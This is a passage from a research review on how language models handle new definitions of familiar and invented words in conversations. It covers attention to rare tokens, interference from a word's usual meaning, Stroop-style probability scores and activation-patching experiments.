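| Measured attention to the definition | Lower for familiar words | Similar for both kinds | Falls with length for both kinds | Similar for both kinds | Similar for both kinds |
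| Repeating the definition just before the question | Helps familiar words a lot | Helps little | Helps both kinds a lot in long dialogues | Helps familiar words a lot | Disputed |

The predictions about measured attention should be treated with caution, since Xiang warns that attention weights are a poor guide to how much information a model takes from a passage. Some tokens, often the first in the text, get a lot of weight but contribute almost no specific information. A definition could therefore get little weight and still determine the answer, or get a lot and have little effect.

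The last entry is disputed because the researchers who describe failures to apply a rule disagree about the remedy. Zhu and Yuan argue that retrieving a rule helps only when the model has lost it, and that a model that already knows the rule needs some control over what it writes. If the problem is prospective memory, a well-timed reminder should help even a model that could always recite the rule. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* therefore tests a version of the prompt that labels the instruction as important and ends with a reminder to follow it.

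Repetition also brings the definition closer, makes it more conspicuous and places it after any misleading talk. If repetition helps with "clinic", any of these changes could be the cause. Repeating the definition of "flimmock" as well would narrow down the cause, because distance is the only explanation in the table that clearly predicts a large gain for both words.

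## Whether familiar words receive less attention

Patel and colleagues' suggestion, taken literally, is that attention weights are smaller when the defined word is familiar, either within the definition or from later uses of the word back to the definition. The closest measurements come from studies of how transformers treat rare and common tokens.

### Heads that favour rare tokens

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, examined small transformers that translate English into Russian, German or French. In every model, one head in the first layer of the encoder (the part that processes the English sentence) affected the output much more than the other seven heads in that layer. This head tended to give its largest weight to the rarest token in the sentence. Excluding sentences made up only of very common tokens, the head in the model trained on film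 and television subtitles gave its largest weight to the rarest token in 66% of sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%. Subtitle sentences average eight tokens, so a random choice would pick the rarest about one time in eight.

In a follow-up, *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) measured how much one token affects the rest of its sentence. They stopped the other tokens from attending to it at one layer and recorded how much those tokens' vectors changed. Rare tokens generally had more influence than frequent ones. In a left-to-right language model, the type closest to a chat assistant, the influence of rare tokens was extreme in every layer. If the same holds for definitions, "flimmock" would influence "meeting" more than "clinic" would, which would give the attention explanation a mechanism.

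The effect may be an accidental result of how the models were trained. When the researchers retrained the models with one in ten input tokens replaced at random, the extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared. They concluded that the rare-word head in the translation models was probably due to overfitting, meaning the models had learned accidental features of their training data.

A similar head exists in GPT-Neo 125M, a small open language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) gave the model the first 50 tokens of a paragraph and measured the attention from the first generated token to each of them. They then ranked the 50 tokens by how often each occurs in a large collection of text. For one head in layer 1, the correlation between attention and frequency was −0.97, so rarer tokens received more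 attention. The researchers added up the attention for each rank before computing the correlation, which smooths out differences between individual tokens. The correlation therefore shows a very regular trend, but not how strong the preference is for any one word.

The words this head gave more attention to included "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", which are rare only in comparison with commas and words like "of". "Clinic" is also rare by that standard, so the head would probably give it more attention too in a sentence about the Thursday review. The attention explanation requires "clinic" to receive less attention than "flimmock", and Stoehr and colleagues did not test invented words. They studied how the model recites paragraphs from its training data, and they speculate that it uses a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look up the rest. That lookup would retrieve text from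 the weights, but a local definition exists only in the conversation.

Evidence from search engines fits the explanation better. *Pathway to Relevance* (2025) examined a cross-encoder, a transformer that reads a search query and a document together and scores how well they match. The paper reports that the model's token vectors store how rare each term is, and that certain heads use this to give matches on rare terms a higher score, much as the standard search formula BM25 does. A chat model that worked this way would find the definition of "flimmock" more easily than that of "clinic". But chat models may not work this way, because they have a different task from ranking documents, where training directly rewards attention to rare terms.

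### Evidence for equal treatment

In *No Clustering, No Routing*, Jing Liu (2025) found no special treatment of rare tokens in the attention of two language models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-410M. Earlier work had identified neurons in a late layer that matter especially for rare tokens, and Liu tested whether attention directs rare tokens to them. The attention patterns of rare and common tokens correlated at 0.89. Liu also computed the Gini coefficient of each token's attention, which is 0 if the weight is spread evenly and approaches 1 if a single token gets all of it. The average was 0.34 for rare tokens and 0.32 for common ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

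Liu also switched off attention heads and measured the activity of the specialised neurons. Switching off the most important single head reduced this activity by about 8%, compared with about 7% for a random head. Switching off every head in a layer reduced it by 42% to 45%. The neurons evidently depend on many heads together, with no dedicated route for rare tokens.

The Gini result is weak evidence against the attention explanation because the Gini coefficient measures how concentrated attention is, not where it goes. Late in a conversation, a "clinic" that gives most of its weight to "lunch" and a "flimmock" that gives most of its weight to "meeting" could have the same score. The paper also defines rarity in two ways. The main text splits 25,088 tokens of web text at the median frequency and counts the lower half as rare, which would include many ordinary words. The appendix describes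 rare tokens as those with fewer than 100 occurrences in a large corpus.

In the follow-up by Voita and colleagues, the vectors of frequent tokens changed more from layer to layer than those of rare tokens, in both the translation models and the language models. The researchers treat this as a sign that frequent tokens took in more information from the text around them. If unfamiliar words prompted a more thorough search of the earlier text, the rare tokens should have changed more. But the most frequent tokens are words like "it" and "of", which mean little without their neighbours, so the result may be weak evidence about a word like "clinic".

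### Rare tokens and invented words

All of these studies concern rare tokens, but an invented word is usually a new combination of common ones, mostly short pieces that also appear in many other strings.

The difference matters because a rare token has had little training. *TIDE* (2026) estimates that the rarest tokens get about a millionth of the training signal of the most common ones, and finds that the vectors of rare tokens shrink during training while those of common tokens grow. The pieces of "flimmock" have probably had plenty of training, so results for rare tokens may not apply to invented words.

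An attention head that favors unusual words would also retrieve the wrong part of the definition. In a chat model, the first "flimmock" cannot draw on the words after it, so extra attention to it from the later request would only retrieve the name again. The preference could still help indirectly if it led the words after the name to take in more information about it, which would make them easier to find. In the translation study's encoders, by contrast, every position could draw on the whole sentence.

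These experiments show that a transformer can learn to treat words differently according to their frequency. None included a definition or a dialogue, so they did not test whether a model still uses a word's new meaning 2,000 tokens later. The translation models processed single sentences, GPT-Neo worked with 50 tokens, and Jing Liu used samples of web text.

### Two confounds

Even if a study found that models pay more attention to the definitions of invented words, familiarity might not be the reason, because invented words differ from familiar ones in at least two other ways. Both are inferred from how attention and tokenizers work, not from measured effects on definitions.

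An invented word may appear only in the definition and the later request, so its only earlier match is in the definition. A familiar word can have several. If a user names a meeting "the clinic" and also mentions the clinic where they had a blood test, a later "clinic" matches both uses. The invented word would have an advantage because it is unique, even if the model did not treat unfamiliar words differently.

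How accurately a model recalls a fact can depend heavily on whether the text contains a conflicting one. Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked five small open models for the code. Although "river" is a familiar word, four of the five models answered at least 97% of the questions correctly when the rest of the text was neutral filler. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens that contained similar sentences about other nouns, accuracy was still 97% to 100%. But when at least one other sentence gave a different code for the river, accuracy fell to between 25% and 52%, depending on the model.

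Liu also measured the share of attention that went to the right sentence, using the eight heads that attended to it most when the text contained nothing else. That share fell from 0.51–0.77 to 0.17–0.31 when the text also contained competing sentences. Part of the loss in accuracy was unavoidable, because the text doesn't show which code for the river is the true one, and a careful human would also have to guess. A remark about a blood test competes less than another code for the river does, because it doesn't redefine anything. Still, the experiment supports the idea that repeating a word draws attention away from the sentence that matters, and that a familiar word is easy to find when it occurs only once.

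Exact repetition probably did not cause the 2023 result, because the instructions for the dialogues ruled out later uses of "overpaid". Related words could have contributed, though. Attention compares vectors instead of spellings, so a query from "overpaid" may partly match "salary" and "pay", which appeared throughout the dialogue and in the table descriptions that followed it. A meaningless string of letters would have no related words to match. *UNREAL* (2026) reports a comparable effect on NoLiMa, a test in which the question and the relevant passage share few words. The right passage was always present, but adding passages that a search system had picked as relevant to the question lowered the score more than adding the same number of random passages.

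The other confound is the number of tokens. "Clinic" is probably one token, and "flimmock" is several. If "flimmock" were five tokens and every token received an attention weight of 0.05, the total would be 0.25 for "flimmock" and 0.05 for "clinic". A researcher who added up the weights would then report five times as much attention to the invented word, although the weight per token was the same.

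Splitting an invented word into several tokens could also help the model find its definition. Many language models contain induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever came after it. If "flimmock" splits into "fl", "imm" and "ock", each piece in the request narrows the search, and by the last piece, the definition may be the only match. A single-token word such as "clinic" gives the model only one piece to match. This advantage would come from the tokenizer, so a familiar word that splits into several tokens, such as "flugelhorn", should share it. Splitting also has a drawback, because the model has to combine the pieces before it can treat them as a name. This might partly explain why invented words scored lower than plausible ones when the definition was close by.

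### Whether out-of-place sentences are easier to find

The idea that a normal-looking definition attracts little attention resembles the isolation effect in human memory, named after the psychologist Hedwig von Restorff. *You had me at hello* (2012), a study of memorable phrasing, summarises the effect as people remembering an item better when it differs from an otherwise uniform list. If language models worked the same way, they should retrieve a sentence from a long text more easily when it clashes with its surroundings.

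Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested whether 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, find a sentence more easily when it is out of place in the surrounding text. Chroma, which makes a database for AI applications, hid sentences about writing advice or search technology in long texts made up of either essays or research papers. In the essays, the models were much better at finding the sentences about search technology, which were out of place there. In the research papers, they found both kinds about equally well.

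The similarity scores make this result weaker evidence for the isolation effect than it first appears. Sentences that fitted the essays scored 0.53 for similarity to them, and out-of-place sentences scored 0.37, a difference of 0.16. In the research papers, the scores were 0.65 and 0.39, a difference of 0.26. The out-of-place sentences stood out more in the papers, yet they were no easier to find. Chroma says that two topics are too few for a general conclusion.

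A second Chroma test went against the idea. Averaged over the different set-ups, all 18 models were better at finding a stray sentence when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the long texts. Chroma had expected the stray sentence to be harder to spot in a jumble than in a coherent argument. A coherent argument may draw more attention away from the stray sentence than a jumble does, but Chroma did not look inside the models.

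A model can even be less likely to use a sentence that seems out of place. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context prompt hack shows the weirdness of LLMs*, in late 2023 Anthropic's Claude 2.1 tended not to answer questions from a single sentence in a long document, especially if the sentence didn't seem to belong there. Anthropic got round this by starting the model's reply with a few words announcing the most relevant sentence in the context, which raised the score from 27% to 98% (Willison, 2023). The document had not changed, so the model must have been able to find the sentence, and its oddness seems to have made the model less likely to rely on it. The added words may also have prompted a better search. Claude 2.1 is long obsolete, but this result suggests that a sentence that looks strange to a reader won't necessarily have more influence on a model's answer.

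### What attention weights leave out

Measuring the attention weights on definitions would not show how much the definitions contribute to a head's output, because that also depends on the vectors the weights multiply. A token with a weight of 0.10 and a vector of length 5 contributes 0.50, which is more than the 0.30 from a token with a weight of 0.30 and a vector of length 1.

BERT, a Google model from 2018, reduces the contribution of frequent words mainly by shortening their vectors. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the model and compared each word's frequency rank with its average attention weight and with the average length of its vector after the attention head had transformed it. The weights had almost no correlation with frequency rank (0.06), but the lengths had a strong one (0.75), with longer vectors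 for rarer words. Without punctuation and BERT's special markers, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.69.

Attention weights don't always reflect how much information a model takes from a word, so a study that compared only the weights for "clinic" and "flimmock" could miss a real difference. Jing Liu's findings on attention patterns have the same weakness. Comparing weights could also suggest a difference where there is none, since BERT gives large weights to punctuation and to the marker between passages but takes little information from them.

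The direction of a vector matters as well as its length. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates this with a question whose answer is "Yuki", where the relevant sentence mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head gives "Eiffel Tower" an attention weight of 0.30, but what it passes on does nothing to make "Yuki" more likely. Another gives it only 0.08 but pushes the model strongly towards "Yuki", so somebody looking at weights would pick the wrong head. The answer also differs from the words the model has to find when a request to "move the clinic" should lead to a calendar search for "Review".

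Gema and colleagues tested which heads a model relies on by disabling some of them, replacing each one's queries with an average query. They scored the models' answers to NoLiMa questions by overlap with the correct wording. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 0.401 when intact and 0.000 after they disabled the 50 heads that contributed most to right answers. It scored 0.292 when they instead disabled 50 heads chosen by an older method, which looks for heads that attend to the same token the model then writes. With the first set of heads disabled, the model could still do sums and recall facts from training, so the damage was specific to using the text.

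Attention weights are still somewhat informative. When Gema and colleagues changed their method to choose heads by attention weights alone, disabling those heads lowered the score to 0.148, and in one of the six models this version reduced performance more than the original. In the experiment with secret codes, attention on the right sentence accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how far the probability of the right answer fell. Yinuo Liu calls this evidence "predictive, not causal", because the experiment did not alter the attention to see whether the answers changed.

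### The missing experiment

To test the attention explanation, researchers would need an open model and dialogues that differ only in the defined word. They would also have to separate the effects of familiarity, repetition and token count, which they could do with five versions of each dialogue.

| Word for the meeting | Has a usual meaning | Tokens | Also occurs elsewhere in the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
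| "clinic" | Yes | One | No |
| "clinic" | Yes | One | Yes |
| "flugelhorn" | Yes | Several | No |
| "flimmock" | No | Several | No |
| "flimmock" | No | Several | Yes |

The extra mention of "flimmock" could be in a remark that doesn't add to its meaning, such as a question about how to spell it. Comparing "flugelhorn" with "flimmock" without the extra mention would show the effect of familiarity when both words have several tokens. Each version would need a matching version with the definition just before the request, since the loss reported in 2023 appeared only in long dialogues.

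In each version, the researchers would measure the attention from the words of the definition back to the name, and from the later name to the definition. They should multiply the attention weights by the vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, and focus on heads that affect the answer, which they could identify beforehand on other dialogues. If the attention explanation is right, "clinic" and "flugelhorn" should lose more attention than "flimmock" as the dialogue gets longer, and the wrong answers should come mostly from the dialogues where the loss is greatest.

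The next step is to change the attention and leave everything else alone. Before the softmax, the researchers can add a number b to the scores of all the tokens in the definition. If these tokens had a total weight of a in some head, the new total is

a·eᵇ / (1 − a + a·eᵇ)

Raising the weight for "clinic" from 0.10 to the 0.30 that "flimmock" might get would require a b of about 1.35. Applying the same boost to an unrelated sentence of equal length would test whether any improvement comes from the definition. Activation patching could test the same link another way. It copies internal states from one run of a model into another, and researchers have already used it on redefined words.

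A better score after the boost would not by itself prove the attention explanation. Interference also predicts an improvement, because extra attention to the definition can outweigh the usual meaning even if the model was already giving the definition a normal amount. The researchers would need to show that the definition of "clinic" got less attention to begin with, and that raising it only to the level of "flimmock" removes the gap in accuracy. They could also lower the attention to the definition of "flimmock" to the level measured for "clinic". If errors with "flimmock" then became as common as errors with "clinic", the difference in attention would be enough to explain the result. If the model still used "flimmock" correctly, the usual meaning of "clinic" would have to be part of the cause.

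## Whether the usual meaning still pulls after a redefinition

Researchers have tested whether a word's usual meaning interferes with a new definition more directly than they have tested whether models attend to the definition. They put the definition and the question in one short prompt, so that the model is unlikely to miss the definition, and check the answer for signs of the usual meaning.

### Early tests with redefined words

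*WINODICT* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) tests models on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "feared" shows that "they" are the councilmen. The researchers replaced "feared" with an invented verb, "to plest", told the model that it means to be scared of something, and had the model choose between the councilmen and the demonstrators. Guessing would give a score of 50%. In a variation, they attached the new definitions to existing words instead of invented ones.

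The best model, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters, did worse with the known words than with the invented ones. When the definition came before the sentence, as it would in a conversation, PaLM scored 72.2% with invented words and 66.1% with known ones on 180 sentences from an older collection. On 316 sentences from a harder collection, it scored 62.7% with invented words and 60.8% with known ones. The researchers also tried putting the definition after the sentence and using a synonym instead of a definition. PaLM scored lower with known words in all eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 8.1 points. Eisenschlos and colleagues took this to imply that the model "is distracted by the surface forms of the words".

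Several of these gaps are small, and 6.1 points on 180 sentences is 11 sentences. PaLM's score on the original sentences from the older collection also fell from 95.6% to 85.5% when the researchers put an unnecessary dictionary definition of the ordinary word in front. Much of the difficulty therefore had nothing to do with conflicting meanings. Still, the direction of the gaps agrees with the 2023 experiment by Patel and colleagues, in which models did worse as a word's usual meaning got further from its new one.

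The contest entry that redefines π as 462 has 1,244 questions, each with one answer that follows the redefinition and one that follows the usual meaning. Human checkers agreed with the intended answer to every question in a sample. McKenzie and colleagues found that in every series of models, the smallest model scored above chance and the largest scored lower than the smallest. In more than half of the series, including PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla, the largest model scored no better than chance.

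Interference would produce this result if more training makes usual meanings harder to override. But a small model could also have reached the right answer, 4, by picking the digit it had just read. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes a similar failure in program code. If a Python program swaps the names of the functions `len` and `print`, the correct way to print the length of x becomes `len(print(x))`, but large models preferred the usual `print(len(x))`.

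Newer models had the same problem. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) redefined 15 mathematical and physical constants and counted how often 19 models gave the answer that would have been right without the redefinition. In the hardest condition, one constant took the value of a very different one and the questions needed several steps of reasoning. Meta's Llama models reverted to the usual value on 3 of the 15 constants at 8 billion parameters, 5 at 70 billion and 8 at 405 billion. With multiple-choice questions, which listed the usual answer among the options, the counts were 3, 11 and 14. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason at length before answering hardly helped.

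A model can revert to the original answer only if it can work that answer out, so the count of reversions tends to be higher for larger models, which can solve more problems. But the 70-billion-parameter model solved 12 of the original problems and the 405-billion-parameter model solved 11, so this doesn't explain the difference between them.

The questions are a bigger problem, because many of the hard ones never mention the redefined constant. One redefines π and then asks for the surface area of the Earth. Redefining a symbol doesn't change the size of the Earth, so a model that gives the usual figure is arguably right. When Stringli and colleagues assigned each constant an absurd value and asked for its first digit, neither the 405-billion-parameter Llama model nor Claude 3.7 Sonnet ever reverted to the usual value. Among the Llama models, reversion rises clearly with size only on the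 hard questions, so the rise may partly reflect a reasonable interpretation of how far a redefinition applies.

### A Stroop test for words

All of these tests count right and wrong answers, so they miss any interference too weak to change an answer. In an experiment that J. Ridley Stroop published in 1935, people took longer to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green than to name the colour of a plain green square. They seldom named the wrong colour, so counting errors would have missed this interference.

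Han-yu Wang applied the same design to language models in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*. In one prompt, a glossary defines "doctor" as "forest", and the model has to give a word related to "doctor" using only the glossary. The correct answer under that definition is "forest", and the distractor is "hospital", which fits the usual meaning. The control prompt replaces "doctor" in both the definition and the question with a word that has weak associations, such as "class". The two answers stay the same, so any difference in the model's preference between the two prompts must come from the replaced word.

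Wang measured that preference with a score:

S(x) = log P(t | x) − log P(d | x)

Here x is the prompt, t is the answer that follows the definition, d is the distractor, and the logarithms are natural. A score above zero means that the model considers "forest" more probable than "hospital". Interference is the amount by which the familiar word lowers the score:

Δ = average S for the neutral prompts − S for the conflict prompt

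For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model, S was about 8.03 with "doctor" and 16.78 with "class". The average over six neutral words was 16.64, so the interference was 16.64 − 8.03 = 8.61.

A score of 16.64 means that the model gave "forest" about 17 million times the probability of "hospital". With "doctor", the ratio was about 3,000. Interference had reduced the odds by a factor of roughly 5,500, but the right answer was still far more probable, so a test of accuracy would have shown no effect.

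The neutral words also make this study useful for judging the attention explanation. "Class" and "slot" are ordinary words, and defining one of them looks about as normal as defining "doctor". If models overlooked definitions of normal-looking words, they should do poorly with both prompts. The difference between the prompts has to come from what "doctor" already means. The study does not compare familiar words with invented ones, so it cannot show how models would have done with "flimmock".

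### Eleven models and four kinds of redefinition

Wang wrote 176 items, phrased each in four ways, and ran them on 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Average interference was positive in all 11, ranging from 1.31 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to 2.71 in Qwen2.5-7B. These averages correspond to about a 4- to 15-fold drop in the odds of the right answer, so the "doctor" example is unusually strong.

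The 11 models are versions of just six. Wang tested five of the six both as base models, trained only to predict text, and after training to follow instructions. The effect also varied from prompt to prompt within each model. Interference was positive for 95% of the prompts in OLMo-1B but for only 61% in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

The items fall into four families. The last column shows how much interference rises for each unit of a word's usual preference for the distractor.

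| Kind of redefinition | Example | Distractor | Average interference | Odds fall by a factor of | Rise per unit of prior preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | "small" means big | tiny | 1.16 | 3 | 0.03 (could be chance) |
| Unrelated meanings | "doctor" means forest | hospital | 3.97 | 53 | 0.20 |
| Another sense or namesake | "jaguar" means car | animal | 2.66 | 14 | 0.15 |
| Technical meanings | "thread" means process | sewing | 2.54 | 13 | 0.19 |

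Few users would choose a redefinition as arbitrary as "doctor" for a forest. Calling a weekly meeting "the clinic" is more like calling a computing process a "thread", because the new meaning has some basis in how people already use the word. The models have presumably read a great deal about computing threads, and the prompt told them which sense applied, yet the sewing sense still had some influence. Choosing a word that suits its new meaning seems to reduce interference from the usual one without removing it.

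Opposites caused the least interference, which is surprising, since no meaning is further from "small" than "big". One possible reason is that opposites often appear together in text, so the word "small" may make "big" more probable and offset some of the interference. The question also asked for a synonym in this family but for a related word in the other three, and Wang notes that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of the family. Average interference was negative only for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on opposites.

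The prompt's phrasing changed the size of the effect. Interference averaged 3.15 when the prompt introduced the new meaning as the rule of a game, 2.06 for a glossary, 1.94 for a definition limited to one passage and 1.75 for a technical document. All four prompts announce the definition plainly, unlike the 2023 dialogues, where definitions appeared as remarks halfway through a chat.

### How the strength of the usual meaning matters

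If interference comes from a word's usual meaning, it should be greater for words with stronger associations. To test this, Wang gave each model a prompt with no redefinition, such as "a word related to doctor is", and measured how much more likely it was to produce "hospital" than "forest". Wang then compared this difference with the interference for the same item.

A stronger preference predicted more interference for unrelated meanings, other senses and technical meanings. For unrelated meanings, five extra units of preference, which multiply the probability of "hospital" relative to "forest" by about 150, were associated with about one extra unit of interference. That would reduce the odds of the right answer by a further factor of 2.7. Across all four families, interference rose by 0.11 units per unit of preference after controlling for word frequency, number of tokens, phrasing, model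 size and several other differences. This estimate stayed positive under other statistical assumptions, although one analysis gave a range as wide as 0.01 to 0.21.

Models do worse with "doctor" than with "class", and the difference grows with the strength of the link between "doctor" and "hospital". This is the study's best evidence that the usual meaning itself lowers performance, because a general difficulty with redefinitions would explain the difference but not why it grows.

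The numbers also bear on the idea that models treat a definition as uncertain evidence. On a logarithmic scale, the formula from Zhu and Griffiths adds prior expectations at full strength to the discounted evidence. If the neutral word favours neither answer, each extra unit of preference for "hospital" should add a whole unit of interference. The measured rise was at most about a fifth of that. Measurement error can make such a relationship look weaker than it is, and Wang did not set out to estimate how models weigh evidence. But on these figures, a plain definition seems to cancel most of a word's usual associations, which is a milder problem than the two meanings competing on equal terms.

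After allowing for the other differences, Wang found less interference in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. The raw averages for the two families tested at two sizes suggest that the effect of size depends on whether a model has had this training.

| Model family | Version | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) | Base | 2.31 | 2.71 |
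| Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) | Instruction-trained | 2.58 | 1.72 |
| Gemma-2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) | Base | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) | Instruction-trained | 2.56 | 1.31 |

In both families, interference rises with size in the base models and falls with size in the instruction-trained ones. This could help reconcile the two studies, since most of the models that McKenzie and colleagues tested had no instruction training. Larger models may learn stronger associations but also benefit more from training to prioritize the prompt. Two families are too few to establish this, and one result from the contest is evidence against it. When models had to copy sentences containing mistakes, two series with extra training on human preferences got worse with size, and more so than the base models. The table's results for instruction-trained models give some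 reason for optimism about assistants, since those are the models people talk to.

### Replacing the model's internal states

A lower score shows that "doctor" caused interference, but not where in the model it happened. Wang looked for the location with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another to see which of them change the answer. An activation is the vector that a layer computes at one position in the text.

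The item in which "small" means big can serve as an example. The question asks for a synonym of "small", the right answer is "big", and the distractor is "tiny". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the neutral prompt, with a word such as "item" in place of "small", and save the activations.
2. Run the prompt with "small" and record how strongly the model prefers "big" to "tiny".
3. Run the prompt with "small" again, but at one layer overwrite the activations at chosen positions with the saved ones. The later layers then continue from the altered activations.
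4. Record the preference again and see how far it has moved towards its value in the neutral prompt.

The measure of success is recovery:

R = (M_patched − M_conflict) / (M_neutral − M_conflict)

M is the margin between the model's raw scores for the two answers, before the softmax converts them to probabilities. Suppose the margin is 6 in the neutral prompt and 4 with "small". If patching raises it to 5.5, recovery is (5.5 − 4) / (6 − 4), or 0.75. A recovery of 1 means patching removed all of the interference, and a negative value means patching increased it.

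Wang patched three positions: the word being defined ("small"), the new meaning in the definition ("big"), and the defined word where it reappears in the question. The experiment used five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters each. For each model, the table's figures come from the layer where patching all three positions worked best.

| Positions patched | Lowest recovery | Highest recovery |
|---|---|---|
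| Defined word | −3.33 | 0.07 |
| New meaning | −1.99 | 0.34 |
| Word in the question | −2.35 | 0.35 |
| Defined word and new meaning | −3.75 | 0.32 |
| New meaning and word in the question | −2.20 | 0.59 |
| Defined word and word in the question | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| All three | 0.92 | 1.06 |

The prompt helps explain the negative values. Overwriting only the first "small" leaves the model with something like a definition of "item" followed by a question about "small". The two no longer match, so the answer "big" has less support than before.

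The success of patching both occurrences of "small" is unsurprising, because these are the only words that differ between the prompts, and replacing them in an early layer is close to giving the model the neutral prompt. The gain from also patching the new meaning, "big", is more informative. "Big" is the same token in both prompts, so patching it can only transfer what that position has taken in from the words before it. Adding it raised recovery by 0.11 to 0.36. The gain also appeared on items that Wang had not used to choose the layer, though with considerable uncertainty in the instruction-trained models.

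This fits how attention should carry a definition forward, with the position of "meeting" storing information from "clinic" so that a later "clinic" can attend to it. The patching results suggest that a word's usual meaning affects what is stored at that position as well as how the model processes the word in the question. Interference could then begin while the model is processing the definition, long before anyone uses the word again.

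### The donor swap

Wang then tested whether the activation for the new meaning had to come from the same item. Both occurrences of "small" still received activations from their own neutral prompt, but the position of "big" received one from a different item, such as one where "happy" means sad. Recovery fell in all 142 combinations of item and model, and average recovery was negative in every model.

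The raw scores show why. Patching all three positions with activations from the same item lowered the distractor's score by 3.1 to 11.1. The donor swap lowered it more, by 5.3 to 13.7, so it strongly suppressed "tiny", but it also lowered the right answer's score by 7.7 to 16.9. With activations from the same item, the right answer's score hardly changed or fell by less than 2 in four of the models, and fell by about 7 in the fifth.

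Weakening a word's usual associations is therefore not enough to make a model follow a definition. An intervention that made a model less likely to associate "clinic" with doctors would not help the user if it also weakened the association with Thursday's meeting. Anyone testing a remedy should look at both scores, because the difference between them doesn't show which one has changed.

The donor swap is weaker evidence about how the model links a word to its new meaning. An activation from the "happy" item carries information about "sad". Putting it where "big" belongs removes much of the information about the right answer, so almost any account of the model would predict a worse result. A better control would use a donor with the same new meaning attached to a different word, and Wang acknowledges that separating the link from the meaning would require this control.

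A more basic limit on the patching results is that all the items were opposites. Opposites showed the weakest interference of any family, and were the only family in which a stronger usual meaning did not clearly predict more interference. The experiment included only items that had shown interference in the model being tested, since otherwise there would have been nothing to recover. It can therefore show how to undo the effect in small models for words like "small" and "hot", but not why a strong association between "doctor" and "hospital" makes the effect larger. It also does not establish that the same positions matter in a much larger assistant working out what its user means by "the clinic".

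### Known Korean words

Two other studies from 2026 found that a model's existing knowledge can limit how it uses new information about language, though neither study redefined a familiar word.

*KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested 21 models on recently coined Korean words. One task was to identify how a word was formed. For example, the Korean expression for a sudden awkward silence is an abbreviation because it keeps one syllable from each of three words. The models saw each word once on its own and once with its correct definition. The researchers compared words coined before each model's training data ended with words coined afterwards.

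Among the 13 commercial models, a definition raised average accuracy in analysing the older words from 53.9% to 57.2%. On the newer words, which the models were less likely to have seen in training, it raised accuracy from 48.5% to 59.3%, slightly above the result for the older words. Kim and colleagues concluded that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word is hard to change, even with a correct definition.

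Definitions probably helped less with older words partly because a definition adds little when the model already knows the word. Without help, the commercial models could correctly define 34.7% of the older words and 11.1% of the newer ones in a related task. If definitions helped only with words that a model could not already define, and helped equally with all of those, a gain of 10.8 points on newer words would imply a gain of about 8 on older ones. The actual gain was less than half that. This calculation is rough because the two tasks used different selections of words, and the older and newer words may also differ in how hard they are to analyse. The resistance that the researchers describe may still explain some of the difference.

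Even then, the resistance concerns how a word was formed rather than what it means, so the result does not measure interference from a usual meaning. A model might know what a Korean abbreviation refers to and still misidentify its parts. The result is useful mainly because it includes models from 2026, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, which both gained more from definitions of newer words. This suggests that prior knowledge can still interfere in recent models.

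### Invented names for familiar things

In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave invented names to familiar objects, whereas the redefinition tests gave new meanings to familiar words. They tested five models that process both images and text. Each model saw a picture of an object captioned with a made-up name, such as "blomwich" for a chair, along with four other captioned pictures. It then saw an altered picture of the same object and had to complete a caption with the name that described it best.

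The 90 objects were 30 ordinary things such as chairs and dolphins, 30 combinations such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and 30 that resembled nothing in the real world. All five models used the invented names least for the ordinary objects and most for the new ones. GPT-4o Mini was especially prone to using the ordinary name instead. Tür and colleagues compare this to how young children tend to assume that a thing has only one name and so are reluctant to accept a second.

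An assistant can be affected by competition between two names for one thing, as well as between two meanings of one name, as with "the clinic". A user who calls the Thursday review "the flimmock" has chosen a word with no usual meaning to interfere with requests. But the meeting already has an ordinary name, and the assistant may understand "the flimmock" yet keep writing "the review" in its replies. This matters if the user wanted the assistant to use the new word too.

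Using the ordinary name is a minor error, if it is one at all. A picture of a chair still shows a chair after somebody has called it a blomwich, and the prompt did not tell the models to avoid the ordinary word. Frequent use of an invented name also does not prove that a model has learned it well. The researchers separately showed one of the models, Qwen2-VL, pairs of completely different objects and asked whether both could have the same invented name. In 30% of cases it agreed, giving a rating of 6 out of 7, most often when the second object was one of the wholly new ones. Some of the apparent success with new objects may therefore come from a tendency to apply an invented name to anything that lacks a name of its own.

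### From a short prompt to a long dialogue

The Stroop-style study is strong evidence that a word's usual meaning can still influence a model after a clear redefinition, at least in models of up to 9 billion parameters. This influence appears when the question comes right after the definition, whereas the loss in the 2023 experiment appeared only in long dialogues.

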